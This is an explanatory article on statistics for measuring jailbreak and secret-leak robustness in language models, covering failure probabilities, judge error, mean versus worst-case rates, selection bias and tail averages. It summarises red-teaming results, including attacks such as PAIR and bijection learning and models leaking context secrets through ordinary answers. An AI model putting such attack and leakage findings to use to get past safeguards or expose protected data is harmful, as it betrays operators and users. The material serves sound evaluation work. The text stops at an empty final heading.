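# Tail-risk metrics for jailbreak and data-leak robustness in language models

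## What a robustness test measures

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Developers train most public models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the harmful help anyway. Companies that build products on these models also put private material in the text the model works from (its context) and instruct the model not to reveal that material. A leak is an answer that discloses protected information, such as a password or a personal record. Harmful help and leaks are both failures, meaning outputs the model should not have given. A model's robustness is its ability to avoid failures when people try to provoke them.

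To measure robustness, testers collect prompts, send them to the model, decide whether each answer is a failure, and count the failures. They then summarize the counts in one or two numbers. The choice of summary matters because two reasonable choices can rank the same two models in opposite order.

### Failure probability

A model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). At higher settings it sometimes picks less probable ones, so a model can refuse a prompt nine times and answer the same prompt the tenth time.

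The failure probability of a prompt x, written p(x), is the chance that one sampled answer to x is a failure. Each answer either is a failure or isn't, but p(x) can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call it query-risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. For leaks, the natural name is leak probability. p(x) depends on the model and its settings as well as the prompt, so changing the temperature or the developer's standing instructions may change it.

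*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measures how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes. Larsen had four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answer each of 876 requests 20 times, and labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. Some of that variation comes from temperature, because the 20 answers span four temperature settings. But at temperature 1.0 alone, with only five answers per request, the label changed for 12.6% to 23.6% of requests. Labels changed for some requests even under greedy decoding, which Larsen attributes to small arithmetic differences in the hardware and to inconsistent labelling.

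A yes-or-no test can also miss memorised text. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave a model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and checked whether it would continue with the next 50. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced 36 tokens and then diverged from the passage, so a yes-or-no test records no leak. With random sampling, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50.

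### The table of results

The raw data from a robustness test form a table with one row for each prompt and one column for each repeated answer. A cell holds 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the fraction of ones in a row estimates p(x). Larsen's table has 876 rows and 20 columns for each model. Many jailbreak tests have a single column, which provides very little information about any one prompt. In such a test, a prompt with p(x) = 0.3 produces a zero seven times out of ten.

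The rows fall into prompt families, groups of prompts that share one kind of approach. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), sorts attacks into seven types by mechanism. These include prompts that another language model writes and refines, conversations that build up over several turns, and prompts that rely on persuasion devised by people. Testers have good reason to track the families because prompts that share a trick may well succeed or fail together, so a tester learns less from 500 rewordings of one trick than from 500 separate tricks.

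A leak test adds a third dimension, the secret. A model might leak one password more often than another, or a short number more often than a long one, so the tester repeats the test with different secrets in the context. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 random numbers as secrets for each model and number length, and sampled 10 answers for each pair of secret and prompt. Each pair has its own leak probability, so a tester who averages over the secrets too early can't tell which ones were exposed.

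### The judge

Something has to fill in the cells. The judge is the rule, model or person that decides whether an output is a failure. For a leak it can be as simple as a search for the password in the answer. For harmful help it is usually another language model, which reads the answer alongside the original harmful request. (Xu and colleagues leave the attacker's rewritten prompt out of this comparison, because the rewriting may have disguised what the attacker wanted.)

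The judge's threshold is part of the definition of p(x). Larsen gives the label counts for three requests that one model handled inconsistently. The last two columns below show the failure probabilities calculated from those counts, first counting only full compliance as a failure and then also counting partial help.

| Request | Refusals | Partial help | Full compliance | p(x), full compliance only | p(x), partial help included |
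|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted content | 2 | 11 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Harmful instructions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Copyrighted passage | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The stricter reading more than doubles every figure and swaps the order of the top two rows. Neither reading is wrong, but a result means little unless the tester says which one applies.

Judges also make plain mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the judge from the true criterion of failure that it stands in for. Suppose the judge flags a fraction TPR (the true positive rate) of real failures and wrongly flags a fraction FPR (the false positive rate) of harmless answers. For a prompt with failure probability p, the rate the tester should expect to record is

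recorded rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

Judge error distorts measured failure rates most, in relative terms, when failures are rare. A very good judge might catch every failure and wrongly flag only one harmless answer in a hundred. For a prompt with a true failure probability of p = 0.6, the measured rate would be about 0.604. For a prompt with p = 0.001, it would be about 0.011, eleven times the true rate.

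Real judges seem to do much worse than that on attack outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with more than 6,000 human labels and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance. The human labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, so the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, were mostly absent. Accuracy over a whole test would be higher. The finding still matters for reported success rates, because those rates count only answers that a judge has flagged. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack draws many answers, and each one is another chance for the judge to err. Judges also disagree with one another. On *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, two recent judges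 gave success rates that differed by about 30% for each of two models.

Leak judges look for the secret in the text, so a leak probability of zero does not rule out leaks in other forms. In experiments by Fairoze and colleagues, eight commercial models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret, and a text-based judge would have scored them as perfect. But decoders trained on each model's ordinary answers recovered two-digit secrets without error from two of the models, and 82% of four-digit secrets from one of those two, Claude Opus 4.6. These are best-case figures, chosen over many prompts and decoders, but blind guessing would get a four-digit number right only once in 10,000 tries.

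The prompts can also be flawed. In a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found requests for tips on using adult dating apps. They concluded that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in the political category. If a helpful answer to a prompt is acceptable, the result doesn't measure robustness, however accurate the judge is.

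### Baseline and defended model

Most tests exist to find out whether some protective measure works. The baseline is the model before the defence or training under test, and the defended model is the same model afterwards. The defence may be a filter on incoming prompts, an extra standing instruction, further training, or a check on the finished answer. The tester fills in the table twice, with the same prompts, and compares. Xu and colleagues express the result as a defence success rate, the fall in the attack success rate (the average over all attempts) as a share of its baseline value. (In some jailbreak papers "baseline" means something else, the success rate of harmful requests sent without any attack.)

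Comparing two models' recorded failure rates assumes that the judge makes each kind of error equally often on both. A defence can easily break this assumption because it changes how the model writes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail in half of their answers and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless answers. For the second, the rates are 90% and 30%. The recorded failure rates are therefore 0.46 and 0.60, a gap that many papers would report as an improvement in safety. Because equal accuracy does not prevent this, the tester has to check both kinds of error on each model.

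### Two tails

People may use "rare failures" to mean failures that are rare in the distribution of outputs or in the distribution of inputs. Angell and colleagues describe these distributions as two axes of evaluation.

One tail risk is a rare bad answer to an ordinary prompt. The model nearly always refuses, so p(x), the probability of a bad answer, is tiny but not zero. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak attached, to five open models. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1.0, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of these hits may be judge errors, since a judge with a false alarm rate of only one in 10,000 would often flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. Still,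 the large differences between models under the same judge suggest that much of the effect is real.

The other is the rare prompt that succeeds often or nearly every time. Here p(x) is large, but few prompts are like that. The same researchers had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain, non-adversarial rewordings of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated a failure probability on Phi-4 of about one in a million for the original wording and 0.19 for the worst rewording. On Qwen2.5-7B, the estimates for the same request were 0.0002 and 0.45. Drawing more answers to the original wording, which adds columns to the table and helps find rare answers, would not have revealed this. Finding rare prompts requires more rows, which means testing more prompts.

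Jones and colleagues measure the two separately, as behaviour frequency and aggregate risk. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, so it picks up prompts that fail routinely. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of many prompts gets a single answer. It can be high even if no prompt is dangerous on its own, because small probabilities add up.

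The average success rate can stay almost the same while the success rates of individual prompts change considerably. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled answers from two older Llama 2 models at a range of settings and found that the average success rate stayed near 0.2, except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

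### An invented population of prompts

Real tests only estimate p(x), so when two summaries disagree on real data, the cause could be the summaries or the noise. The population below is invented so that every failure probability is known and noise can be ruled out.

| Prompt family | Number of prompts | p(x) of each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 498 | 0.001 |
| B | 498 | 0.001 |
| C | 498 | 0.001 |
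| D | 498 | 0.001 |
| E | 8 | 0.6 |

There are 2,000 prompts. Families A to D contain the rare bad answers, since the model refuses each of their prompts 999 times in 1,000. Family E contains the eight rare bad prompts, each of which succeeds more than half the time. Real families are never this uniform, and a real tester would have to estimate the last column from a table of zeros and ones.

An operator about to release this model would want to know how many failures ordinary traffic will produce. That depends on the number of queries and on the mix of prompts users send, which the population above does not specify. Angell and colleagues point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce about one harmful output a day. A security team would want to know what a determined attacker can achieve by seeking out family E, staying with it once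 found, and trying again after a refusal. A developer who has just added a filter or a round of training would want to know whether the defence helped, which requires a second table and a summary that can still show a change between the two.

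## Mean rates and worst-case rates

The invented population of 2,000 prompts has a worst-case failure rate of 60%. Its mean failure rate is 0.34% or 12.1%, depending on how the tester weights the prompts.

### How the weights decide the mean

A mean failure rate gives each prompt x a weight w(x). The weights add up to 1, and

mean failure rate = sum over all prompts of w(x) × p(x).

The prompt-weighted mean gives each of the 2,000 prompts the same weight. One answer to each prompt would produce, on average, 1,992 × 0.001 = 1.992 failures from families A to D and 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 from family E, for a mean failure rate of 6.792 / 2,000, or 0.34%. The family-weighted mean averages the prompts within each family and then averages the five families, which gives (4 × 0.001 + 0.6) / 5, or 12.1%. It gives a prompt in family E 62 times the weight of a prompt in family A.

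Since families A to D behave identically, the result depends only on s, the share of the total weight that falls on family E:

mean failure rate = 0.001 + 0.599 × s.

| Summary | Weight on family E (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-weighted mean | 0.4% | 0.34% |
| Family-weighted mean | 20% | 12.1% |
| Maximum | 100% | 60% |

The maximum fits the same formula because it puts all the weight on the worst prompt. Extreme quantiles and tail averages fall between the mean and the maximum. A tester can take the maximum over prompts or over family averages. Both give the same result here because the prompts in family E are all alike. If family E also had eight prompts that never worked, its average would drop to 30%, while the maximum over prompts would stay at 60%.

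Testers often set the weights without meaning to. If someone writes 92 more rewordings of the family E prompts, bringing that family to 100, the prompt-weighted mean rises from 0.34% to 3.0%, though the model hasn't changed. The family-weighted mean stays the same, but it depends on how the tester groups prompts into families. Splitting family E's original eight prompts into two families of four raises it from 12.1% to 20.1%.

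In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests each. Under one of their three judges, a language model with written scoring instructions, the average success rate was 26.8% for the attacks alone and 24.7% when they also counted the plain requests, sent without any attack. Both averages are correct, but readers need to know which cases each one includes.

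Weights have a clear practical meaning when they match each kind of prompt's share of real use. Chouldechova and colleagues make this point about comparisons between categories of harm. If the prompts in each category follow the harmful requests that users actually send, a higher rate for one category means that the deployed system complies with those requests more often. If the dataset's creators made up a list for each category, the lists may differ in difficulty, so a higher rate for hate speech than for adult content may only reflect harder prompts. A tester who doesn't know the traffic can still publish the rate for each kind of prompt, so that an operator who does can apply the right weights later.

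### When the mean is enough

For some purposes the mean is all an operator needs. Suppose users send n prompts, each drawn independently with the same weights as the mean, and the model answers each prompt once. A single draw picks prompt x with probability w(x) and then fails with probability p(x). Adding this up over all prompts gives the mean, so each draw is safe with probability 1 − mean. All n draws are safe with probability (1 − mean)^n, and therefore

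chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − mean)^n.

At the prompt-weighted mean failure rate of 0.34%, the chance of at least one failure is 29% in 100 prompts, 50% in 204 and 97% in 1,000. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk. The expected number of failures in n prompts is n times the mean rate, or about 3.4 per thousand.

The formula does not depend on how failures are spread across prompts. A second hypothetical model, the flat model, fails on each of the 2,000 prompts with probability 0.34%. It has no especially dangerous prompts, yet it produces as many failures on ordinary traffic as the invented model does. An operator whose test prompts resemble real traffic, and who only wants to forecast the number of failures, does not need the maximum.

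The two models have the same mean failure rate, but they are no longer equivalent when people choose their prompts. An attacker who knows one family E prompt and sends it three times gets at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.4³, about 94%. Against the flat model, three tries at any prompt succeed about 1% of the time.

Repetition can also make the formula overestimate the risk. Suppose a user picks a prompt at random and sends it ten times. The formula with n = 10 gives a 3.3% chance of at least one failure, but the true chance is 1.4% because all ten tries use the same prompt, and most prompts almost never cause a failure.

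Successful prompts also spread. If someone posts a family E prompt on a forum and the prompt grows to 1% of all traffic, the mean failure rate rises from 0.34% to 0.94%. A million queries would then produce about 9,400 failures instead of 3,400. The original mean was right only for the original traffic, so the operator has to measure the new mix to know the new rate.

Even where the mean is the right summary, a small test may estimate it badly. The eight prompts in family E supply 4.8 of the 6.792 expected failures, or 71% of the mean. A random test of 100 prompts misses all eight about two times in three. The expected result is then 0.1%, less than a third of the true mean. If the test includes exactly one of the eight, the expected result is 0.7%, about twice the true mean. These errors would average out over many tests, but a tester usually runs only one. Drawing more answers to the same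 100 prompts doesn't help, because it doesn't change which prompts are in the test.

Sampling by family helps, but only if the tester already knows that family E exists. The tester could then take all eight prompts from family E and 20 from each of the others, 88 in total, measure each family separately, and weight the results by the families' true sizes.

### What the maximum adds and what it depends on

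The worst-case rate is the highest failure probability over a stated set of prompts, families, secrets or attempts. It is the natural summary when an attacker can search for a good prompt and keep using it. Adding harmless prompts also cannot lower it. A million of them would drive the invented population's prompt-weighted mean towards zero but leave its maximum at 60%.

The maximum depends on the stated set of prompts, because adding prompts can raise it but never lower it. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that any rate that keeps the best of several attacks or model settings also generally rises with the number of options. A laboratory that tries 10,000 prompts will therefore tend to publish a worse maximum than one that tries 100, even if their models are identical.

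The maximum also depends on who chose the prompts. A random sample of 100 prompts from the invented population has about a two in three chance of containing no family E prompts, in which case the highest failure probability in the sample is 0.1%. A skilled attacker who starts with family E reaches a failure probability of 60% with a single prompt. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the worst case for each harmful request as the highest-scoring attack among a set of candidates, so a different set can give a different worst case.

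High maxima are therefore easier to trust than low ones. A well-measured maximum of 60% proves that at least one prompt makes the model fail that often. A maximum of 0.1% could mean that the search missed worse prompts, so its value as evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

### Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates

So far we have assumed that the failure probabilities are known. In practice, a tester estimates each one from a few answers and reports the highest estimate, which is usually too high.

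Suppose a tester samples ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts that all have p = 0.1, so the true maximum failure rate is 10%. Each prompt has a 0.0016 probability of producing five or more failures, but the probability that at least one of the 1,000 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0016)^1,000, or about 80%. The tester will therefore usually report a maximum of at least 50%.

The error grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of answers sampled per prompt. The table shows the average of the highest observed rate when every prompt has a true failure rate of 10%.

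| Number of prompts | 10 answers each | 100 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 23% |

The bias remains even when some prompts really are worse. In the invented population, each of the eight family E prompts has a true failure rate of 60%. If the model answered each prompt ten times, the highest of the eight observed rates would average about 81%.

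Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size when someone measures several candidates on fresh data and keeps the one with the highest score:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and κ is the number of standard deviations by which the top score is expected to exceed the average. The factor h² is the share of the variation due to real differences between the candidates. If all the variation is real, h² = 1 and the top score is accurate. In the example with 1,000 identical prompts, h² = 0, so the whole gap between the top score and the average is error.

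Model benchmarks have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) lowers the leading score on a leaderboard by 0.9 percentage points, to 78.3%, to correct for it. According to the paper, among equally good models, those near the top of the table tend to have inflated scores and those near the bottom deflated ones. The correction is much smaller than the 40-point error in the example above because the highest of 1,000 estimates based on ten answers each is much less accurate than a typical leaderboard score.

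Jailbreak research is especially likely to count lucky successes because attackers often stop at the first success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) defines an attack success rate with an adjustable number of evaluations and finds that the rate can fall sharply when the number goes from 1 to 10. The attack is no weaker, but prompts that succeeded once by luck no longer count. In the invented population, if a tester sends each of the 2,000 prompts once, about seven will succeed, and on average two of those will come from families A to D, where p is only 0.001. Sampling ten more answers to each successful prompt would easily separate those from the rest. Xu and colleagues similarly complain that existing evaluation frameworks typically report one attack success rate without measuring whether the attack succeeds again on another run.

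A developer who tries several defences and keeps the one with the lowest measured failure rate will tend to underestimate that defence's true failure rate. Measurement error can also be misleading when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse* works through the case of a harmful change where the standard deviation of the measurement error is as large as the harm. Suppose a new filter truly raises the failure rate by one percentage point, and the standard error is also one point. The filter will appear to lower the failure rate about 16% of the time, and in those cases the apparent improvement will average about half a point.

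The remedy is to draw fresh answers to the prompt with the highest rate and estimate its rate from those answers alone. In the example with 1,000 identical prompts, this fresh rate would average 10%, which is correct. The fresh rate is an unbiased estimate for the chosen prompt, but that prompt may not be the true worst one, so the fresh rate tends to underestimate the maximum. The original rate tends to overestimate it. Reporting both would give the reader a rough idea of the range.

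### Versions of one attack

The maximum over attacks has a further complication, because most attacks come in several versions. A researcher has to choose a template, a number of rounds or some other setting, and usually publishes the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best version with the average version:

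VSM = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate.

A VSM of 0 means all versions work equally well, and a VSM of 0.8 means the published figure is five times the average. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of harmful requests on which at least one version succeeded.

The researchers used 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak test set, and tried two attacks on small open models. For PAIR, they combined three templates with one, two or three rounds of refinement, making nine versions. For bijection learning, they combined six values of one setting with six of another, making 36 versions.

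| Model | Attack | Best | Mean | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PAIR | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | Bijection learning | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | PAIR | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Bijection learning | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bijection learning | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

In the two Mistral rows, bijection learning is the stronger attack when judged by its best version, but PAIR is stronger by the mean. An attacker who knows the best settings would therefore prefer bijection learning, while someone who picked a version at random would do better with PAIR.

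Maple and colleagues agree that the results should include the best version, since it represents what an attacker can do, but they argue that reporting it alone is not enough because an attacker can also switch versions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best version succeeds on 17 requests out of 100, and the 36 versions together succeed on 43. A developer who protects only the 17 leaves the other 26 open. Their argument seems right, and the extra reporting takes little work, since a researcher who has picked the best version must already have run the others.

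The VSM is less convincing, because the mean depends on which versions the researcher chose to include. On Mistral-7B, about 69% of bijection learning's successes come from the six versions whose encoding leaves every letter unchanged. Those six have a mean success rate of about 66% and a VSM of 0.19. The other 30 versions have a mean success rate of about 6%, and including them raises the VSM to 0.80. Maple and colleagues ask researchers to state how they weight the versions, but no weighting seems natural here, because an attacker doesn't pick settings at random from a grid.

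Like any maximum, UC tends to rise as versions are added, because each one is another chance to succeed. The researchers read the gap between the best version and the union as a sign that different versions work on different requests, but some of the gap could be luck. At three rounds, the three PAIR templates succeed on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests on Mistral-7B. If each template's successes fell on requests at random, the union would be 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or about 93%. The actual union is 88%, so the gap doesn't require any special match between templates and requests. A fairer check would run the best version as many times as there are versions and compare the combined coverage of those runs with the union.

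Judge errors also accumulate when a request counts as broken if any of its answers is judged a success. Nguyen and colleagues warn of this problem in any procedure that selects among many responses. With 36 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would count about 30% of requests as broken even if every attack failed. In the bijection results for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 versions recorded no successes in 2,400 answers, so the judge was probably not randomly flagging harmless answers at a rate near 1%.

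### The worst of nine attacks, before and after a defence

The worst attack may differ between a baseline model and a defended one. A tester comparing the two has to decide whether to measure the baseline's worst attack on both models or find the worst attack on each.

Suppose a defence cuts attack X's success rate from 90% to 10% but leaves attack Y's at 80%. If we track only X, the strongest attack before the defence, the success rate falls from 90% to 10%. If we instead use the strongest attack at each stage, it falls from 90% to 80%. The first comparison applies to an attacker who keeps using X, and the second to one who switches to Y once the defence is in place.

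With true failure probabilities, the separate comparison can never show a larger improvement than following the attack that was strongest before the defence. Both start from that attack's original rate. After the defence, the separate comparison uses the highest rate of any attack, which must be at least as high as that attack's new rate.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, provide data for both comparisons. They applied nine attacks to 100 harmful requests on three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B). To estimate each failure probability, they forced the model to begin its answer with each of its 100 most likely first tokens, sampled 100 continuations of each, and weighted the results by the probability of that first token. Their defence makes the model less likely to begin with tokens that often led to harmful answers. They use it to study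 the models and don't offer it as a product.

The table shows average failure probabilities before and after the defence, with the relative reduction in brackets. Every row except the first uses an attack chosen separately for each request.

| Attack used in the comparison | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | 0.468 → 0.234 (50%) | 0.234 → 0.119 (49%) | 0.079 → 0.010 (87%) |
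| Worst before and worst after, chosen separately | 0.977 → 0.885 (9%) | 0.884 → 0.647 (27%) | 0.439 → 0.058 (87%) |
| Worst before, followed through | 0.971 → 0.565 (42%) | 0.882 → 0.478 (46%) | 0.435 → 0.037 (91%) |
| Worst after, traced back | 0.913 → 0.867 (5%) | 0.738 → 0.638 (14%) | 0.218 → 0.044 (80%) |

On Gemma 3, a developer could report that the defence halves the average failure rate, or that it cuts the success of the strongest attacks by 42%. If the attacker can choose again after the defence is applied, success falls by only 9%. On Qwen 3.8 the choice of comparison matters much less, and the defence looks effective by all four. Unlike the mean, the worst-case figures therefore distinguish a defence that works against all nine attacks from one that lets a few still succeed.

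Zhou and Wang warn against confusing the second row with the last two, because the rows also differ in how they use the data. They took the highest estimates directly for the second row, but for the last two they randomly split the continuations of each first token into three groups: 16 to choose the attack, 16 to set up the defence, and the rest to measure the result. They repeated the split 20 times. Using separate groups means that the same lucky results can't both determine the choice of attack and inflate its score. It also prevents the defence from being tuned to the answers used to evaluate it.

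Before the defence, the two methods agree to within about half a percentage point. Each estimate rests on thousands of continuations, so noise inflates the maximum only slightly. The differences are somewhat larger after the defence. On Qwen 3.8, the directly maximised figure is 0.058, about a third higher than the held-out figure of 0.044. Selection bias may explain part of this gap, and the rest may arise because the held-out method sometimes selects an attack that isn't the strongest.

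A small selection sample can lead a tester to pick the wrong attack. Zhou and Wang repeated the search for the attack that best survives the defence with 4, 8 and 16 continuations per first token. On Qwen 3.8, the measured failure probability of the chosen attacks was 0.018, 0.033 and 0.044. The model and the defence stayed the same, but the search got better at finding attacks that survived. With only four continuations, the chosen attacks did worse after the defence was applied than attacks chosen only for their strength beforehand. A tester who uses too small a selection sample can therefore make a defence look better than it is, even if the measurement sample is clean.

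### When success rates can be compared

The examples so far compare results within one study, but readers more often compare attack success rates from different papers. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity.

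A 2023 paper compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B, a model now several generations old. It reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. For GCG, the testers generated one answer to each final prompt. For Generation Exploitation, they generated 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 answers will be. The gap between 89% and 31% may therefore reflect the number of attempts more than the quality of the attacks.

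Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar check on a larger comparison of 17 attacks, in which each attack got about 50 attempts and the plain requests only one. They sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. In the original comparison, the best attack succeeded on 88%, and most of the others on less than 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent advantage seems to have come from extra attempts.

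Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers, while one called DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one answer. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five answers, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

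Success rates also depend on how researchers choose the best attack. They can report the rate of the single attack with the highest average across all requests, or choose the best attack for each request and then average. Suppose there are two requests and two attacks, and each attack always breaks a different request and never breaks the other. The first method gives 50% and the second gives 100%. Maple and colleagues' best rate uses the first method, and Zhou and Wang's worst-of-nine figures use the second. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, papers call both of these "Top-1". They add that some rates come from the same requests on which the researchers developed the attack, while others come from new requests. Rates from the development requests include the selection bias described above.

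Two studies can match on all these points and still lack valid measurements. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks, including translating requests into less common languages. Translation had the highest success rate (96.0%) under a judge that only searched for refusal phrases, but the lowest (2.7%) under a judge that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read 50 answers selected from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

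## Extreme quantiles and tail averages

Extreme quantiles and tail averages fall between the mean and the maximum because both describe a stated fraction of prompts, those with the highest failure probabilities. The quantile is the failure probability that only these prompts exceed, and the tail average is their mean failure probability.

### Definitions

Let α be the stated fraction, such as 1%. A high failure probability is bad, so the tail is always the upper end of the distribution. The quantile at level 1 − α is

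Q(1 − α) = the smallest value v such that at least a fraction 1 − α of the prompts have p(x) ≤ v.

The 99th percentile is Q(0.99). The tail average is the mean of the quantiles from that level upwards:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

For a finite list of prompts, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of p(x) over the worst fraction α, ranked by p(x). The term comes from finance, where the quantile itself is called value-at-risk (VaR).

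Conventions vary between papers. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) uses β for the level instead of α for the fraction, so its 0.9-CVaR is the average of the worst 10%. Papers that train models on rewards use the lower tail, because a low reward is the bad outcome.

The invented population has 1,992 prompts with p(x) = 0.001 and eight, in family E, with p(x) = 0.6.

| Summary | Result |
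|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 0.1% |
| 99.9th percentile | 60% |
| Average of the worst 5% (100 prompts) | 4.9% |
| Average of the worst 1% (20 prompts) | 24% |
| Average of the worst 0.1% (2 prompts) | 60% |

Family E makes up only 0.4% of the prompts, so all of it lies above the 99th percentile, which would stay at 0.1% even if every family E prompt always succeeded. The average of the worst 1% includes the family, because all eight of its prompts are among the 20 worst. That average is (8 × 0.6 + 12 × 0.001) / 20 = 0.24, or 24%, and it would rise to 40% if those eight prompts always succeeded.

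The 99th percentile and the average over the worst 1% of prompts can therefore rank models differently. Suppose a second model fails 5% of the time on 40 of the 2,000 prompts and 0.1% of the time on the rest. Its 99th percentile is 5%, compared with 0.1% for the first hypothetical model, so it looks much worse by that measure. But its average failure rate is lower than the first model's, both on the worst 1% of prompts (5% instead of 24%) and on all prompts (0.20% instead of 0.34%).

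A tail average also has a weakness, because it mixes how many prompts are bad with how bad they are. Twenty prompts at 24% each would give the same result as family E. Reporting the average for two or three values of α usually separates these cases. For the worst 0.1%, family E's average rises to 60%, whereas the average for twenty equal prompts would stay at 24%.

### Estimating the tail from a sample

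Testers rarely have the whole population of prompts, so they usually draw n prompts at random, estimate p(x) for each, and sort the estimates into what statisticians call order statistics. The estimated 99th percentile is the value at rank 0.99n from the bottom, rounded up, and the estimated average of the worst 1% is the mean of the top 0.01n values. With 1,000 prompts, these are the 11th-highest value and the mean of the ten highest. With 100 prompts, the estimated average of the worst 1% is the single highest value.

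The sample has to be large enough to reach the tail at all. Each random prompt has a probability of 1 − α of falling outside the worst fraction α, so n prompts all miss it with probability (1 − α)^n. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α).

| Quantile | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 59 |
| 99th percentile | 299 |
| 99.9th percentile | 2,995 |

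A tester would need at least 748 prompts to have a 95% chance of drawing one or more from family E. If a tester knew p(x) exactly for 299 random prompts, the highest value would be a 95% upper confidence limit on the 99th percentile. With fewer than 299 prompts, the tester couldn't give an upper limit below 100% at that confidence without assuming something about the shape of the tail, as forecasting methods do.

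A larger sample gives a two-sided confidence interval. Among 1,000 random prompts, the number above the true 99th percentile follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10. It is below 4 about 1% of the time and above 17 slightly more than 1% of the time. The interval from the 18th-highest value to the 4th-highest therefore contains the 99th percentile with at least 95% confidence. In the invented population, a sample of 1,000 contains four or more family E prompts slightly more than half the time, and the interval then runs from 0.1% to 60%. An interval that wide indicates that failure probabilities jump near the 99th percentile, which the point estimate of 0.1% does not show.

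The tail average is also noisy. The ten highest values in such a sample might include two from family E, or six, giving an estimate of 12% or 36%. Small samples tend to underestimate the tail average. With 100 prompts, the estimate is 60% about a third of the time and 0.1% otherwise, so it averages 20%, below the true value of 24%.

It can be easier to fix a threshold and estimate the share of prompts above it, which Jones and colleagues call behaviour frequency. *BEAVER* (2025) does this with a program that calculates bounds on each prompt's failure probability instead of sampling answers. The program labels each prompt risky, safe or open, and the researchers then put a confidence interval on the risky share. With 300 prompts, raising the confidence from 95% to 99% lowers the bottom of the interval by only one or two percentage points. The top of the interval covers only prompts the program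 labelled risky, so the true share may be higher if some open prompts are also risky.

### When a test finds no failures

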